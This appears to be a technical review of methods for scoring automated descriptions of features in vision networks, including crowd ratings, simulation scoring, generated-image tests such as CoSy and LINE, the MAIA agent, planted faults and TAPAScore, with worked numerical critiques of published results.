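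Whether human raters are worth paying for depends on the budget. SigLIP alone was about as accurate as 800 ratings per description from people alone, or 100 ratings combined with SigLIP's estimates. Combining the two worked best between about 100 and 1,000 ratings per description, and human ratings alone worked best above that. These thresholds come from ImageNet categories, which SigLIP mostly recognizes well. For tissue slides or satellite images, human raters might be worth paying for even on a much smaller budget.

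### Five labelling methods compared

For the main study, the researchers chose five labelling methods that had done well in an automatic comparison. Crowd workers then judged the methods' descriptions of 100 features in a late layer of ResNet-50 and 100 in a vision transformer. One of the methods was MAIA, in which a multimodal language model writes and runs code to experiment on a feature. Linear Explanations was limited to one concept per feature. The table gives average correlations, first with a fixed prior of 5% and then with SigLIP's estimates as the prior.

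| Method | ResNet-50, fixed prior | ResNet-50, SigLIP prior | Vision transformer, fixed prior | Vision transformer, SigLIP prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.126 | 0.180 | 0.102 | 0.245 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.102 | 0.136 | 0.093 | 0.157 |
| INVERT | 0.098 | 0.147 | 0.064 | 0.117 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.101 | 0.118 | 0.069 | 0.090 |
| MAIA | 0.088 | 0.099 | 0.056 | 0.126 |

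Linear Explanations came first in every column. The two methods that rely on language models, Describe-and-Dissect and MAIA, never beat the best of the simpler methods. The researchers think Linear Explanations did well because it is the only method that fits the whole range of activations. They attribute the weaker results of Describe-and-Dissect and MAIA to descriptions that fit only the strongest activations, and to uneven quality. MAIA produced some of the best descriptions in the study, such as "Vibrant Green Elements in Nature", but it sometimes returned "Undetermined Selectivity", which no rater could match to an image. The researchers suspect that language models would do better on sparse autoencoder features, whose top-activating images may be more representative.

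The size of Linear Explanations' lead depends on the prior. The method gained more than any other when SigLIP supplied the prior, and its score on the vision transformer more than doubled. This version of Linear Explanations also uses SigLIP to choose its concepts, which may explain part of the gain. With the fixed prior, its lead over CLIP-Dissect was not statistically significant on either network (p = 0.06 and p = 0.43). The researchers got similar results with SigLIP 2, but a newer model from the same family may well share the older one's errors.

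Another of their tests, which does not use SigLIP, supports the ranking. For each category in three other image collections, they picked the ResNet-50 feature whose description was closest in meaning to the category's name. They used the collection's labels to measure how well that feature identified the category. Linear Explanations did better on two collections, with average AUCs of 0.787 and 0.746 compared with 0.763 and 0.727 for CLIP-Dissect, and the two methods scored almost the same on the third. The ranking therefore seems right, though the lead is probably smaller than it appears in the SigLIP columns.

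The low scores in the table are partly due to the raters. If even a perfect description of a rare concept would score only about 0.35 under the fixed prior, a score of 0.10 is poor, but not as poor as it looks. The researchers did find a few features in the vision transformer with scores above 0.5, including one that seems to respond only to ibexes and mountain goats.

### Predicting activations from a description

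Most judges answer yes or no, but a feature's activation varies in strength. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that uses graded predictions and is now usually called simulation scoring. It involves three models, as described in Bau Lab's course notes, *Automated Interpretability*. The subject model contains the neuron under study. The explainer reads texts marked with the neuron's activation on each word or part of a word, and writes a short explanation. The simulator uses that explanation to predict the activations on other text. The score is usually the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

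This is close to a direct test of accuracy, because it measures what a reader could predict from the description. But the simulator has to give a number for every word, which takes a lot of computation. EleutherAI, an AI research group, proposed two easier tasks. In detection, the judge sees several texts and picks out those that activate the feature. In fuzzing, each text has some words marked, and the judge decides whether those are the words that activate the feature. Smaller models can do detection reliably, so researchers can test more texts from across the activation range.

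All these scores apply only to the kind of text used in the test. OpenAI, where Bills and colleagues worked, warned that even a high-scoring explanation could do very badly on unusual text, because it only describes a correlation. McCann argues that a high score on detection or simulation also can't show that a description singles out one feature.

### Simulation with image captions

Chiaburu and colleagues adapted simulation scoring to images by turning parts of photographs into text:

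1. They divide each photograph into a grid of 16 squares, and LLaVA 1.5, a vision-language model, describes the textures, shapes and colours in each square.
2. The explainer reads the captions for five top-activating images, with the feature's activation on each square as a whole number from 0 to 10, and writes a one-sentence description.
3. The simulator reads this description and the captions for ten other images, five with high activations and five chosen at random. It predicts the activation on each of the 160 squares.
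4. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

The explainer and the simulator never see an image. In these experiments, they were also the same language model, a version of Google's Gemma.

Scoring squares instead of whole photographs makes it easier to catch a description that names the wrong object. When a bird sits on a branch, the two often fall in different squares, so a description that names the bird will predict the wrong squares for a feature that responds to branches. Each photograph therefore supplies some of its own hard negatives. The random half of the test is still as weak as in any other top-and-random sample.

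In one published example, the explainer described a feature as one that "primarily responds to green vegetation". This description scored 0.76, but it may be too narrow. Among the squares the explainer was given, one of blue sky with white clouds had an activation of 6, the same as a green leaf and higher than a grassy field, which had 5. Two squares of feathers had only 3. The feature may respond to the background behind birds in general, which often includes leaves and grass. In the test, the simulator predicted 0 for a square of water with an activation of 2. It also predicted 8 or 9 for several squares with a real activation of 5, but correlation barely penalizes this error because it ignores the scale of the predictions.

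#### Shuffled captions

To check that the captions carried useful information, Chiaburu and colleagues shuffled them for each feature. With the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, the average score fell from 0.354 to −0.014. The original score therefore can't be due to the order of the squares or the typical spread of activations.

But this control doesn't test the descriptions, because shuffling would ruin the predictions from good and bad descriptions alike. A stricter control would keep the captions and give the simulator a description of some other feature. The simulator reads the captions for all ten images together, so it might guess that five similar images are the active ones. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) studies this kind of shortcut in language models by measuring how well a rule can score from the way the test items were built.

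#### Comparison with people

Chiaburu and colleagues also compared the simulator with the 16 people who had described the features for branches and water. They calculated two scores for each test photograph, one from Gemma's predictions and one averaged over the people's. They left out the six photographs in which the feature was inactive everywhere, because the score is a correlation, which is undefined when the feature's activation never varies. On the other 14, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.62, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87.

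The data are too limited to support the researchers' conclusion that their procedure captures the quality of a description as people perceive it. The researchers acknowledge that this estimate is imprecise, and its interval is wide enough to be compatible with either almost no relationship or a very close one. The photographs also come from only two features, and both Gemma and the participants did better on water (0.88 and 0.63) than on branches (0.66 and 0.51). This difference alone could produce a positive correlation, even if Gemma and the participants disagreed about which photographs of water were easy.

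Both features were also unusually easy for Gemma. Its average score over 200 features was only 0.35 with the same kind of sparse autoencoder, vision model and photographs. A study that included low-scoring features would be more useful, because it could show whether people fail on them too.

### Interpretability metrics that disagree

Researchers often judge sparse autoencoders by measures that require no descriptions. Chiaburu and colleagues compared several of these measures with the simulation score for three autoencoder designs, each trained on three vision models and three collections of photographs. The "vanilla" design penalizes activity, TopK keeps the largest 20% of activations, and matching pursuit picks features one at a time, up to 100. The table shows each design's average results over the nine combinations of model and photograph collection.

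| Design | Share of features active | Reconstruction (R²) | Monosemanticity score | Simulation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 50% | 0.957 | 0.040 | 0.257 |
| TopK | 20% | 0.944 | 0.022 | 0.079 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 0.950 | 0.006 | 0.346 |

All three designs rebuild the vision model's numbers well, but their simulation scores differ greatly. Matching pursuit ranks first on the simulation score but last on the monosemanticity score, which should be high when the images that activate a feature resemble each other. Across all 27 combinations, only three pairs of metrics had a correlation stronger than 0.6 in either direction, and none of these pairs included the simulation score or the monosemanticity score. Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that no single metric of this kind can establish that features are interpretable.

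Part of the disagreement probably comes from how they calculate the monosemanticity score:

MS = Σ aᵢ · aⱼ · Sᵢⱼ / (n(n − 1))

The sum covers all pairs of different images, a is the activation rescaled from 0 to 1, and S is the similarity between the two images. Dividing by the number of all pairs, active or not, makes the score depend on how often a feature is active. For the invented feature that is active on 100 of 10,000 photographs, the score would be about 0.0001 even if all 100 photographs were identical. A feature active on half the photographs could reach 0.25. The low scores for matching pursuit may therefore be weak evidence about whether its features are coherent.

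The vanilla autoencoders are also unusually dense, with half of the 12,288 features active on a typical patch, so the low simulation scores may not apply to autoencoders with stronger sparsity penalties.

A low simulation score can have several causes. The feature may have no simple meaning, the captions may leave out the relevant detail, the explainer may write a poor description, or the simulator may misuse a good one. *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) raises this as a general problem with scoring features through written explanations. The choice of model also affects the score. With the same autoencoder features and photographs, the average score ranged from 0.20 with the smallest version of Gemma to 0.35 with the 12-billion-parameter version.

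### The same model as explainer and judge

When the same model writes a description and judges whether it fits, some of the model's errors don't lower the score. Suppose a feature responds to malamutes, and the model mistakes malamutes for huskies. It describes the feature as "husky", then decides that "husky" fits the photographs of malamutes that activate the feature. If the test contains few real huskies, the description gets a high score, though a judge who knew the breeds would have given it a low one. A person who reads the description will then wrongly expect huskies to activate the feature.

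*DECODE* (2026), a study of how automated descriptions of language model features fail, acknowledges that a model may favour its own explanations when it scores them. The researchers argue that their scores reduce this bias because the judge classifies examples instead of rating explanations. That should help with a preference for familiar wording, but not with the malamute mistake, which the model makes while classifying. The researchers also collect three independent explanations for each feature and measure how much they agree, which can expose a claim that only one explainer makes. Agreement is less informative if all the explainers tend to miss the same things.

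Changing only the explainer also leaves the result ambiguous. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) compares explanations by Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini, with Gemini Flash judging both. Using one judge keeps differences between judges from affecting the comparison, but if Gemini Flash's explanations score higher, they may be better, or they may only work better with Gemini Flash as the judge.

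Having each model judge both sets of descriptions would help separate these possibilities. Suppose model A gives its own descriptions 0.70 and model B's 0.62, while model B gives A's descriptions 0.60 and its own 0.64. Each model scores its own descriptions higher. A's lead is 0.08 when A judges and −0.04 when B judges, so changing the judge shifts the lead by 0.12, more than the apparent difference in quality under either judge.

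In the captioned version of simulation scoring, two different language models would share a source of error because both use LLaVA's captions. If LLaVA's caption for every small bird is "a brown bird", neither model can recover the species. Chiaburu and colleagues note that newer models could take the photographs as input directly, which would remove the dependence on captions. But models trained on similar photographs and captions may still confuse the same animals, so a second model is only partly independent.

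The most direct way to find shared errors is to have someone who knows the subject check a small sample of images by hand. The sample must include images on which the description seems to have predicted the feature's activation correctly, as well as those on which the judge's answer and the activation disagree. Checking only the disagreements would miss the malamutes, because the judge says that "husky" fits them and the feature is active.

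## What do generated and edited images add to the test?

In the example collection of 10,000 photographs, every sled appears with a dog in snow, so no score based on these photographs can show that "sled" is the wrong description. An image generator can produce the missing cases, such as an empty sled in snow or a dog in snow without a sled. An editing model can replace the sled in an existing picture and leave the rest almost unchanged. If the activation stays the same, the sled probably doesn't matter. Meissen and colleagues gave an explainer pairs of synthetic images that differed in one property, and similar pairs can test an existing description.

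Generated images show the sled without its usual surroundings only if the prompt specifies this. A generator given just the word "sled" may well add snow and dogs, because sleds often appear with them in its training data.

### Scoring a description with generated images

Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, introduced an automatic test with three steps:

1. An image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, draws 50 images of whatever the description names.
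2. The network processes these images and a control set of ordinary photographs, such as ImageNet's validation collection. For a channel, the program averages the grid of activations.
3. The program compares the two groups of activations with two scores.

The first score is the AUC that INVERT uses, with generated images in place of labelled ones and control images in place of unlabelled ones. The second is the mean activation difference (MAD), measured here in standard deviations:

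MAD = (average activation on generated images − average on control images) / (standard deviation on control images)

A description that is too broad scores lower on this test. Suppose all 50 images generated for "dog in snow" have an activation of 1, as do 1% of the control photographs, and the other control photographs have 0. The AUC is then 0.995, counting ties as half, and the MAD is (1 − 0.01)/0.0995 = 9.95. If only 10 of the 50 images generated for "dog" include snow, and only those have an activation of 1, the AUC falls to about 0.6 and the MAD to about 1.9.

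### Sanity checks and an early ranking

Kopf and colleagues checked the scores on neurons whose correct label they knew, using 50 categories in each of four ImageNet classifiers. The true category name had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, compared with 0.44 to 0.49 for a random category name. The average MAD was 6.5 to 13.1 for true names and close to 0 for random ones. The classifiers responded similarly to generated and real images of a category, though slightly more strongly to the generated ones.

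This is good evidence that the generator draws common objects recognizably. But a random category is usually very different from the right one, so the check doesn't show whether the test can distinguish a correct description from a nearly correct one.

Random labels can also be a misleading baseline in early layers. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) describes a similar test with 40 generated images per concept. In the first layers, random labels scored close to 0.5. The researchers suspect that none of the available labels suited those layers, so the best and worst labels produced nearly the same response.

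Kopf and colleagues then compared three labelling methods on 50 neurons from a late layer of each of six networks. The table gives the averages over the networks.

| Method | AUC | MAD |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.89 | 3.5 |
| INVERT | 0.88 | 3.0 |
| MILAN | 0.56 | 0.4 |

INVERT had the highest AUC on four networks and tied for first on another, but it has an advantage because it chooses its labels by AUC. MILAN's low scores may be partly due to the image generator, since MILAN often produced phrases such as "white areas" or "similar patterns", which are hard to turn into images. Vague phrases are usually poor descriptions, but "white areas" could be exactly right for a feature in an early layer. The ranking is now mainly of historical interest because it includes neither Linear Explanations nor Describe-and-Dissect.

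### Why narrow descriptions score well

If every generated husky in snow activates the feature, "husky in snow" gets an AUC of 0.995 and a MAD of 9.95, the same scores as "dog in snow". The control set contains photographs of other breeds that also activate the feature, but they make up only 0.6% of the set and barely affect the result. A test that uses only generated examples of the description measures something close to precision, which Oikarinen and colleagues showed doesn't penalize narrow descriptions.

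The narrow description, "husky in snow", will even have a higher MAD than the correct one if huskies activate the feature more strongly than other breeds do. A polysemantic feature has the same problem, because "cat faces" would score very well for the neuron that also responds to cars.

To detect this error, we need images that the description excludes. Labradors in snow would quickly show that "husky in snow" is too narrow, but a description excludes countless images, and someone has to think of the right ones. Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, took them from competing descriptions of the same neuron:

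1. For each of three descriptions, GPT-4 writes seven prompts for images that should activate the neuron and seven for unrelated images.
2. The researchers pool all 42 prompts.
3. For each description, a second copy of GPT-4 picks the seven prompts that fit it best and the seven that fit it worst.
4. DALL-E 3 draws the images, and the researchers compare the neuron's average activations on the two groups.

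Suppose a neuron responds to both trains and dogs, but one description mentions only trains. If another description mentions dogs, some of its prompts may be among the seven that fit "trains" worst. If so, the images generated from those prompts will activate the neuron and show that the first description is incomplete.

This helps less with "husky in snow". A prompt for a labrador in snow fits that description much better than "a red bus" does, so it would rarely be among the worst seven. The method also can't find a trigger that all the descriptions leave out. A more direct remedy would be to ask a language model for near misses that each change one part of the description. Testing the description on a large random sample of real photographs would also help catch triggers that nobody thought of.

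### Generation errors and accidental triggers

A low score can mean that the description is wrong or that the generated image doesn't match it. Rott Shaham and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 1.5 had trouble with negative instructions, such as a flagpole without a flag, and sometimes gave a property to the wrong object. InstructPix2Pix, which they used for editing, sometimes failed to remove an object, removed a different one, or changed too much of the picture. They reduced these errors by asking for replacements instead of deletions, such as replacing a bow tie with a plain shirt.

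The wording of the prompt also affects how closely generated images resemble real ones. According to an appendix to *CoSy*, asking for a realistic close-up photo produced the images most similar to ImageNet's photographs of objects, while a simple "photo of" worked better for scenes. Asking for a painting worked worst for both.

Generated images can also activate a feature by accident, through an extra object, an unusual texture or a trace of the editing process. In CoSy, only the test images are synthetic, so many descriptions could score highly for a feature that responds to the look of generated pictures. The low scores for random labels suggest that this is uncommon among output neurons, but hidden neurons may differ. Rott Shaham and colleagues avoid the problem by generating both groups of images with the same model.

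For edited images, a similar control is to make an equally large but irrelevant change. If replacing the sled with a bench lowers the activation, replacing a tree with a lamp post should not. A person or a separate model that doesn't know the activations should also check that the images contain what the prompt asked for. Otherwise, it would be easy to dismiss only the images that contradict the description.

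### An agent that runs its own experiments

Rott Shaham and colleagues tested descriptions from MILAN, human experts and MAIA, an agent they built from GPT-4V. MAIA writes short programs that retrieve the 15 images that activate a neuron most, generate or edit images, and measure the neuron's response. After each experiment, it revises a list of hypotheses. It can also prompt a second copy of GPT-4V to describe the images without giving it the hypotheses.

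MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models* describes how MAIA investigated one neuron. The photographs that activated the neuron most strongly showed people in formal clothes, or chins and necks in close-up. MAIA made images to test facial expressions, chins and neckties as possible triggers. When it added a bow tie to a picture of a face, the neuron's activation rose.

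The top-activating photographs showed ties and chins together, so they couldn't establish which one the neuron responds to. The edit separated them by changing one and keeping the other. A single edit is still weak evidence, because the neuron might respond to anything worn around the neck. A careful test would use several faces and also add scarves and necklaces.

#### Neurons with known behaviour

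To test MAIA against correct answers, the researchers built 85 synthetic neurons from models that find and outline any object named in a text. Some responded to one concept, such as stripes, and others to either of two, such as trains or instruments. A third group responded to one concept only when another was present, such as a dog with a leash. The last two groups are useful because they differ in the same way as "dog or snow" and "dog in snow".

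Crowd workers saw the correct label and two descriptions, and chose the description that matched the label better. They preferred MAIA's description to MILAN's 73% of the time, and the experts' to MILAN's 83% of the time. They preferred MAIA's to the experts' 53% of the time, but this isn't evidence that MAIA was better, because the margin of error is about 7 percentage points. The experts described only a quarter of the neurons, and there were ten judgments for each. The paper reports a much smaller margin, which is implausible for so few judgments.

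These results rank the methods, but they don't show how often MAIA's descriptions were correct. The synthetic neurons also respond only to things the detection models can find, so they can't imitate a neuron that responds to an edge or to the radiating pattern shared by flowers and bicycle wheels.

#### Neurons in trained networks

The researchers also applied MAIA to 100 neurons in each of three networks. The table gives the difference between the average activations on the best-fitting and worst-fitting images, calculated from the paper's results for each layer. (Some of the paper's overall averages for DINO don't match its layer results.)

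| Network | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | MAIA | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| DINO | 1.3 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| CLIP (ResNet-50 version) | 1.1 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.4 |

MAIA beat MILAN on all three networks, as the researchers report. But CLIP-Dissect, which runs no experiments, did about as well as MAIA on two of those networks. MAIA's large lead on DINO comes mostly from a single layer. These results fit the later crowd comparison, in which MAIA never came first.

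In another test, crowd workers read a description and chose which of four sets of real photographs strongly activated the neuron, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Depending on the network, they were right 65% to 79% of the time with MAIA's descriptions, 48% to 66% with MILAN's, and 70% to 85% with the experts'. The three wrong sets were random, so a description could be too broad or too narrow and still lead to the right choice.

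#### Dogs and their backgrounds

The best evidence that MAIA's experiments help comes from a classifier for four dog breeds, described in MIT CSAIL's *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024). In the training images, each breed usually appeared with one type of background, such as snow or a beach, while the test images mixed the pairings. From 50 informative neurons, MAIA chose 22 that each seemed to respond to one breed regardless of background. The researchers then trained a new final layer on only those neurons.

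| Neurons used | Accuracy on the mixed test images |
|---|---|
| Original classifier (512) | 73.1% |
| All 50 informative neurons | 77.9% |
| 22 chosen at random | 70.5% |
| 23 chosen from MILAN's descriptions | 78.6% |
| 23 chosen from GPT-4V's descriptions of top-activating images | 69.0% |
| 22 chosen by MAIA | 83.7% |

GPT-4V did much better when it could run experiments, as part of MAIA, than when it only saw top-activating images. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because MAIA was told to look for robust neurons, while in the image-only condition the researchers chose neurons by hand using GPT-4V's descriptions. The dataset also suited MAIA, because all its dog images came from an earlier version of MAIA's image generator.

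#### Stopping too early

MAIA sometimes gave too much weight to a single result. In one case, it generated an underwater image that activated a neuron more strongly than any of the photographs had, then wrote an overly specific description without further tests. Its instructions may have encouraged this. MAIA was instructed to update its hypotheses only when activations were higher than in previous experiments, which favours finding the strongest trigger over writing a complete description.

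Later agents use newer models. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) adapts MAIA's tools for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and *AnyBottle* (2026) uses a MAIA-style agent to label sparse autoencoder features over 25 rounds. Better models may make fewer reasoning errors, but they will still write narrow descriptions if their instructions reward only high activations.

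### Searching for the highest activation

*LINE* uses a simpler loop with no editing and no free choice of experiments:

1. The program starts a scoreboard with ten ImageNet categories, five that activate the neuron strongly and five chosen at random.
2. Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, reads the scoreboard and proposes a new concept. From "strawberry" and "cherry", for example, it might propose "red fruit".
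3. Stable Diffusion XL draws five images of the concept from different angles and in different lighting.
4. The neuron's average activation on these images becomes the concept's score.
5. After ten rounds, the language model proposes a summary of the three best concepts. The program scores the summary too, then returns the concept with the highest score.

For one neuron, the starting categories included "pool table" and "dumbbell", and the loop arrived at "weightlifting". On average, the best label was one the language model proposed for 25% of neurons and an ImageNet category for the rest. When the researchers doubled the number of rounds, scores improved quickly for about five rounds, then more slowly until about the fifteenth.

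LINE's average MAD on the CoSy test was 3.71, ahead of CLIP-Dissect (2.74), Describe-and-Dissect (2.06) and INVERT (1.81). However, LINE searches for almost exactly what CoSy measures, and both use the same image generator. When LINE used a different generator, FLUX, its CoSy scores fell but stayed above those of the other methods, and its correlation on real photographs hardly changed. Part of its lead on CoSy therefore came from the shared generator.

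LINE is also biased towards narrow descriptions, because it keeps whichever concept has the highest average activation. The summary step is meant to find broader concepts, but LINE keeps a broad concept only if it scores higher than the narrow ones. For the weightlifting neuron, the summary "table-based exercise" did not score highest. The researchers acknowledge that CoSy may favour specific concepts, and that LINE may explore only one of a polysemantic neuron's triggers.

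The researchers also edited real scenes to check some of the labels. Removing a volcano from one picture and a steam train from another reduced the activation of the corresponding neurons almost to zero. These are selected examples, and in other cases the editing model failed to remove the object or left visible traces. Unlike LINE's search, though, the edits test whether the named object is necessary for the activation in a given scene.

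### Descriptions of neurons in monkeys

The same approach works outside machine learning. *Letting the Neural Code Speak* (Lad, Franke and colleagues, 2026) describes neurons in the macaque brain areas V1, an early stage of visual processing, and V4, a later one. It uses a "digital twin", a network trained on recordings from monkeys to predict each neuron's response to any image.

For each neuron, the twin ranked 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote a detailed caption for each of the 15 most activating and 15 least activating images. It then used the captions to write a hypothesis about what excites the neuron, what suppresses it and what does not affect it. The researchers asked for concrete visual terms, such as "a glossy dark sphere with a bright highlight" instead of "an eye". They analysed the least activating images only for neurons that are normally active enough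 for suppression to be meaningful.

To verify a hypothesis, Gemini wrote 15 varied prompts for each kind of image, and Imagen 4.0 generated the images from them. The hypotheses often didn't specify position or angle, so the researchers rotated, shifted and resized each image to find the version with the most extreme predicted response. As a control, they adjusted random photographs in the same way. The table gives the share of neurons for which the images passed a threshold set by the twin's responses to the ImageNet photographs.

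| Area and type of hypothesis | Neurons | Threshold | Generated images | Random photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4, activating | 205 | Above the 95th percentile | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| V4, suppressing | 166 | Below the 5th percentile | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V1, activating | 438 | Above the 95th percentile | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V1, suppressing | 343 | Below the 5th percentile | 56.6% | 23.5% |

The control's 8.8% is too low for a fair comparison, because the figures for generated images use each neuron's best image. The best of 15 random photographs would pass the 95th percentile for 54% of neurons (1 − 0.95¹⁵), even without rotation, so the 8.8% can't be based on the best of 15. A stricter threshold gives more convincing evidence. In V4, the best generated image passed the 99th percentile for 84.4% of neurons, while the best of 15 unrotated random photographs would pass it for about 14%.

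The hypotheses for V1 mostly described edges, fine or coarse patterns, and contrast. Neuroscientists already knew that V1 neurons respond to these properties, and the prompts didn't mention this, so the agreement is a useful check. Suppression in V1 was harder to describe, perhaps because precise angles and spacings are difficult to put into words or draw.

Testing both ends of the range improves on CoSy, but the activating images still can't reveal when a hypothesis is too narrow. For one V4 neuron that responds to eye-like shapes, the generated images produced extreme responses even though they didn't reflect that the background could be any colour.

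The verification also relies on the twin, so an error in the twin could affect both the choice of photographs and the test of the hypothesis. Lad and colleagues kept only neurons whose responses the twin predicted fairly well, which were 84% of those recorded in V1 and 52% in V4. They describe direct tests on live animals as an essential next step.

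## How can the scoring be checked when a feature's true meaning is unknown?

Lad and colleagues could compare their descriptions of V1 neurons with what neuroscientists already knew. Most features can't be checked this way because nobody knows the right description. Researchers therefore test a scoring method on cases where they know the answer, as Oikarinen and colleagues did with output neurons and Rott Shaham and colleagues did with synthetic ones. They also test it on controls that should score badly, such as random features.

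### Functions with known behaviour

Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023), in *FIND*, wrote more than 2,000 functions for language models to describe. The functions take numbers or text as input, not images. Most do arithmetic or rearrange letters, but 200 behave like features. Each of these takes a word and returns a number between 0 and 1 for how closely the word relates to a hidden concept, such as road transport. For 60 of the 200, a word related to either of two concepts gets a high number, as with a polysemantic feature.

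To grade a description, a second language model reads it and picks which of three examples it fits. One example comes from the function being described and two come from other functions, so guessing would be right a third of the time. The table gives GPT-4's results.

| Type of function | With fixed examples | Choosing its own inputs | With both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden concepts | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.89 |
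| Factual relations, such as country to capital | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.92 |

When GPT-4 chose its own inputs, it tended to start with common words such as "apple" and "dog", which don't help identify a function for arachnids. The fixed examples helped a lot because they always included two words related to the concept.

The known answers also exposed a weakness in the grading. GPT-4 described the letter-rearranging functions both in words and in code. The word descriptions scored 0.82, but the code reproduced the function's output only 23% of the time. Some of the code may have contained small bugs, but the grading of the word descriptions was also lenient because its wrong options came from randomly chosen functions. A vague description could pass, just as "dog" can pass a test with random inactive photographs. By the researchers' count, the best agent failed to describe 48% of the functions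 adequately.

### Faults planted in an image classifier

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted mistakes in a network and tested whether interpretability tools helped people find them. They retrained ResNet-50 on a collection in which they had altered or mislabelled a few photographs. This gave the network 12 faults of three kinds:

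- Some faults need a small picture pasted onto the photograph. A smiley face makes the network answer "bullfrog" 96% of the time.
- Others need a change of style. A photograph redrawn in the style of elephant skin becomes "ice cream".
- The rest need a real object in the scene. A fork makes the network answer "cicada" 31% of the time.

The researchers used nine methods to produce images that might reveal each trigger. For each method, 100 people looked at the images and chose the trigger from eight options, so random guesses would be right 12.5% of the time. People were right 49% of the time with the best method, but no method helped them find the style faults. Visualizing neurons inside the network worked less well than visualizing the output for the wrong answer. The researchers think this is because a trigger usually activates a combination of neurons, while each neuron also responds to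 other things.

Casper and colleagues also had CLIP answer the same questions, and it did worse than people. They could not have shown this using features with unknown meanings, because they would have had no correct answers to compare with CLIP's.

The researchers warn that planted faults may be much easier to find than natural ones, because planting creates an unusually strong link between the trigger and the answer. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a later contest in which entrants had to find four secret faults. Two of the five entries found all four, but both used methods that can compare the faulty network with a normal one, which makes the planted changes stand out. That comparison isn't available for an ordinary feature, because there is no copy of the network without it.

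Researchers have since planted known behaviour in many more vision models. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* uses 130 object recognition models, such as a bird detector that gives a lower score when the bird isn't on a beach. An agent describes what each model depends on, then generates images that should score high or low if the description is right. If the two groups score too similarly, it starts another round of experiments. Because the planted behaviour is known, researchers can check whether descriptions that pass this test are correct.

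### Matching features to labelled concepts

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) takes its answers from concepts that people had already labelled in photographs. The CUB collection has photographs of birds labelled with 312 attributes, such as a striped breast, and the COCO collection has everyday scenes labelled with 80 kinds of object. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders with 128 to 4,096 features on the lists of numbers that CLIP and DINOv2 produce for whole photographs.

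In the simplest version of their method, the program matches each attribute to the feature with the highest F1. But an autoencoder may split one concept over several features, so the main version builds a group of up to three:

1. It picks the feature that best fits the photographs with the attribute. The formula penalizes activity on the wrong photographs more than missing some of the right ones.
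2. It sets aside the labelled photographs on which that feature is active.
3. It repeats the search on the remaining ones and stops when another feature no longer improves the group's F1.

The group counts as active on a photograph if any of its features is. Suppose 100 photographs show a striped breast. Feature A is active on 50 of them and no others, feature B is active on 90 of them and 60 others, and feature C is active only on the 50 that A misses. B has the highest F1 on its own (0.72, compared with 0.67 for A and C). But if the program started with B, adding more features could not remove the 60 wrong photographs. Using the formula in step 1, the program starts with A or C, and the two together match the attribute exactly.

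The matching score is the average F1 over all attributes. Larger autoencoders have more features that could match by chance, so the researchers subtract the score of an untrained autoencoder when they compare autoencoders of different sizes.

#### Pairs of images that differ in one attribute

A feature can seem to match an attribute only because that attribute often appears alongside what the feature actually detects. To test for this, Klotz and colleagues used the image editor FLUX.2 to make pairs of pictures that should differ in a single way. In the synCUB pairs, the editor changes one attribute of a bird, such as a solid breast to a spotted one. In the synCOCO pairs, it removes every object of one kind from a scene.

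| Collection | Pairs generated | Pairs kept | Concepts changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| synCUB | 3,063 | 2,933 | 43 attributes |
| synCOCO | 9,000 | 2,534 | 79 kinds of object |

A classifier checked the edits first, and people then rejected 36% of the 2,504 synCOCO pairs it had passed, mostly because part of the object was still visible. People checked every synCOCO pair in the final collection. For synCUB, they checked only the pairs the classifier had flagged, and the researchers estimate that up to about 10% of the unflagged pairs contain errors.

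#### Calculating TAPAScore

The Targeted Attribute Perturbation Alignment Score (TAPAScore) measures whether the matched features respond to an edit in the right direction. For each pair, the program calculates:

δ = (1 if the group is active after the edit, otherwise 0) − (1 if it was active before, otherwise 0)

It does this for the group matched to the added attribute and the group matched to the removed one, then averages each over all pairs:

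TAPAScore = average δ for the added attribute − average δ for the removed attribute

Suppose 100 edits change a solid breast to a spotted one. The group for "spotted" switches on in 50 pairs and off in 5, so its average is 0.45. The group for "solid" switches off in 40 and on in 10, so its average is −0.30. The TAPAScore is 0.45 − (−0.30) = 0.75. The highest possible score is 2 for synCUB but 1 for synCOCO, because synCOCO's edits don't add anything to the image.

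This is a much harder test than using random inactive images. One feature matched to "sports ball" was strongly active on four tennis pictures, including one with no ball. If the feature responds to tennis in general, it should stay active when the ball is removed.

The researchers also measured how often groups switched on or off when the edit should not have affected their attributes. This happened 12% of the time on synCOCO and 21% on synCUB. They consider these figures low, but 21% means many of the bird features are not very selective. Random switches in both directions would cancel out in TAPAScore, so they can't explain a high score.

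#### Trained and untrained autoencoders

Klotz and colleagues then compared trained autoencoders with an untrained one and with random activations. A score that measures whether training has found meaningful features should be much lower for the untrained autoencoder. The table gives the results for CLIP.

| Score | What it measures | Untrained autoencoder compared with trained ones |
|---|---|---|
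| Matching score | Fit between features and labelled concepts | Clearly lower |
| TAPAScore | Response to changing one concept | Close to zero |
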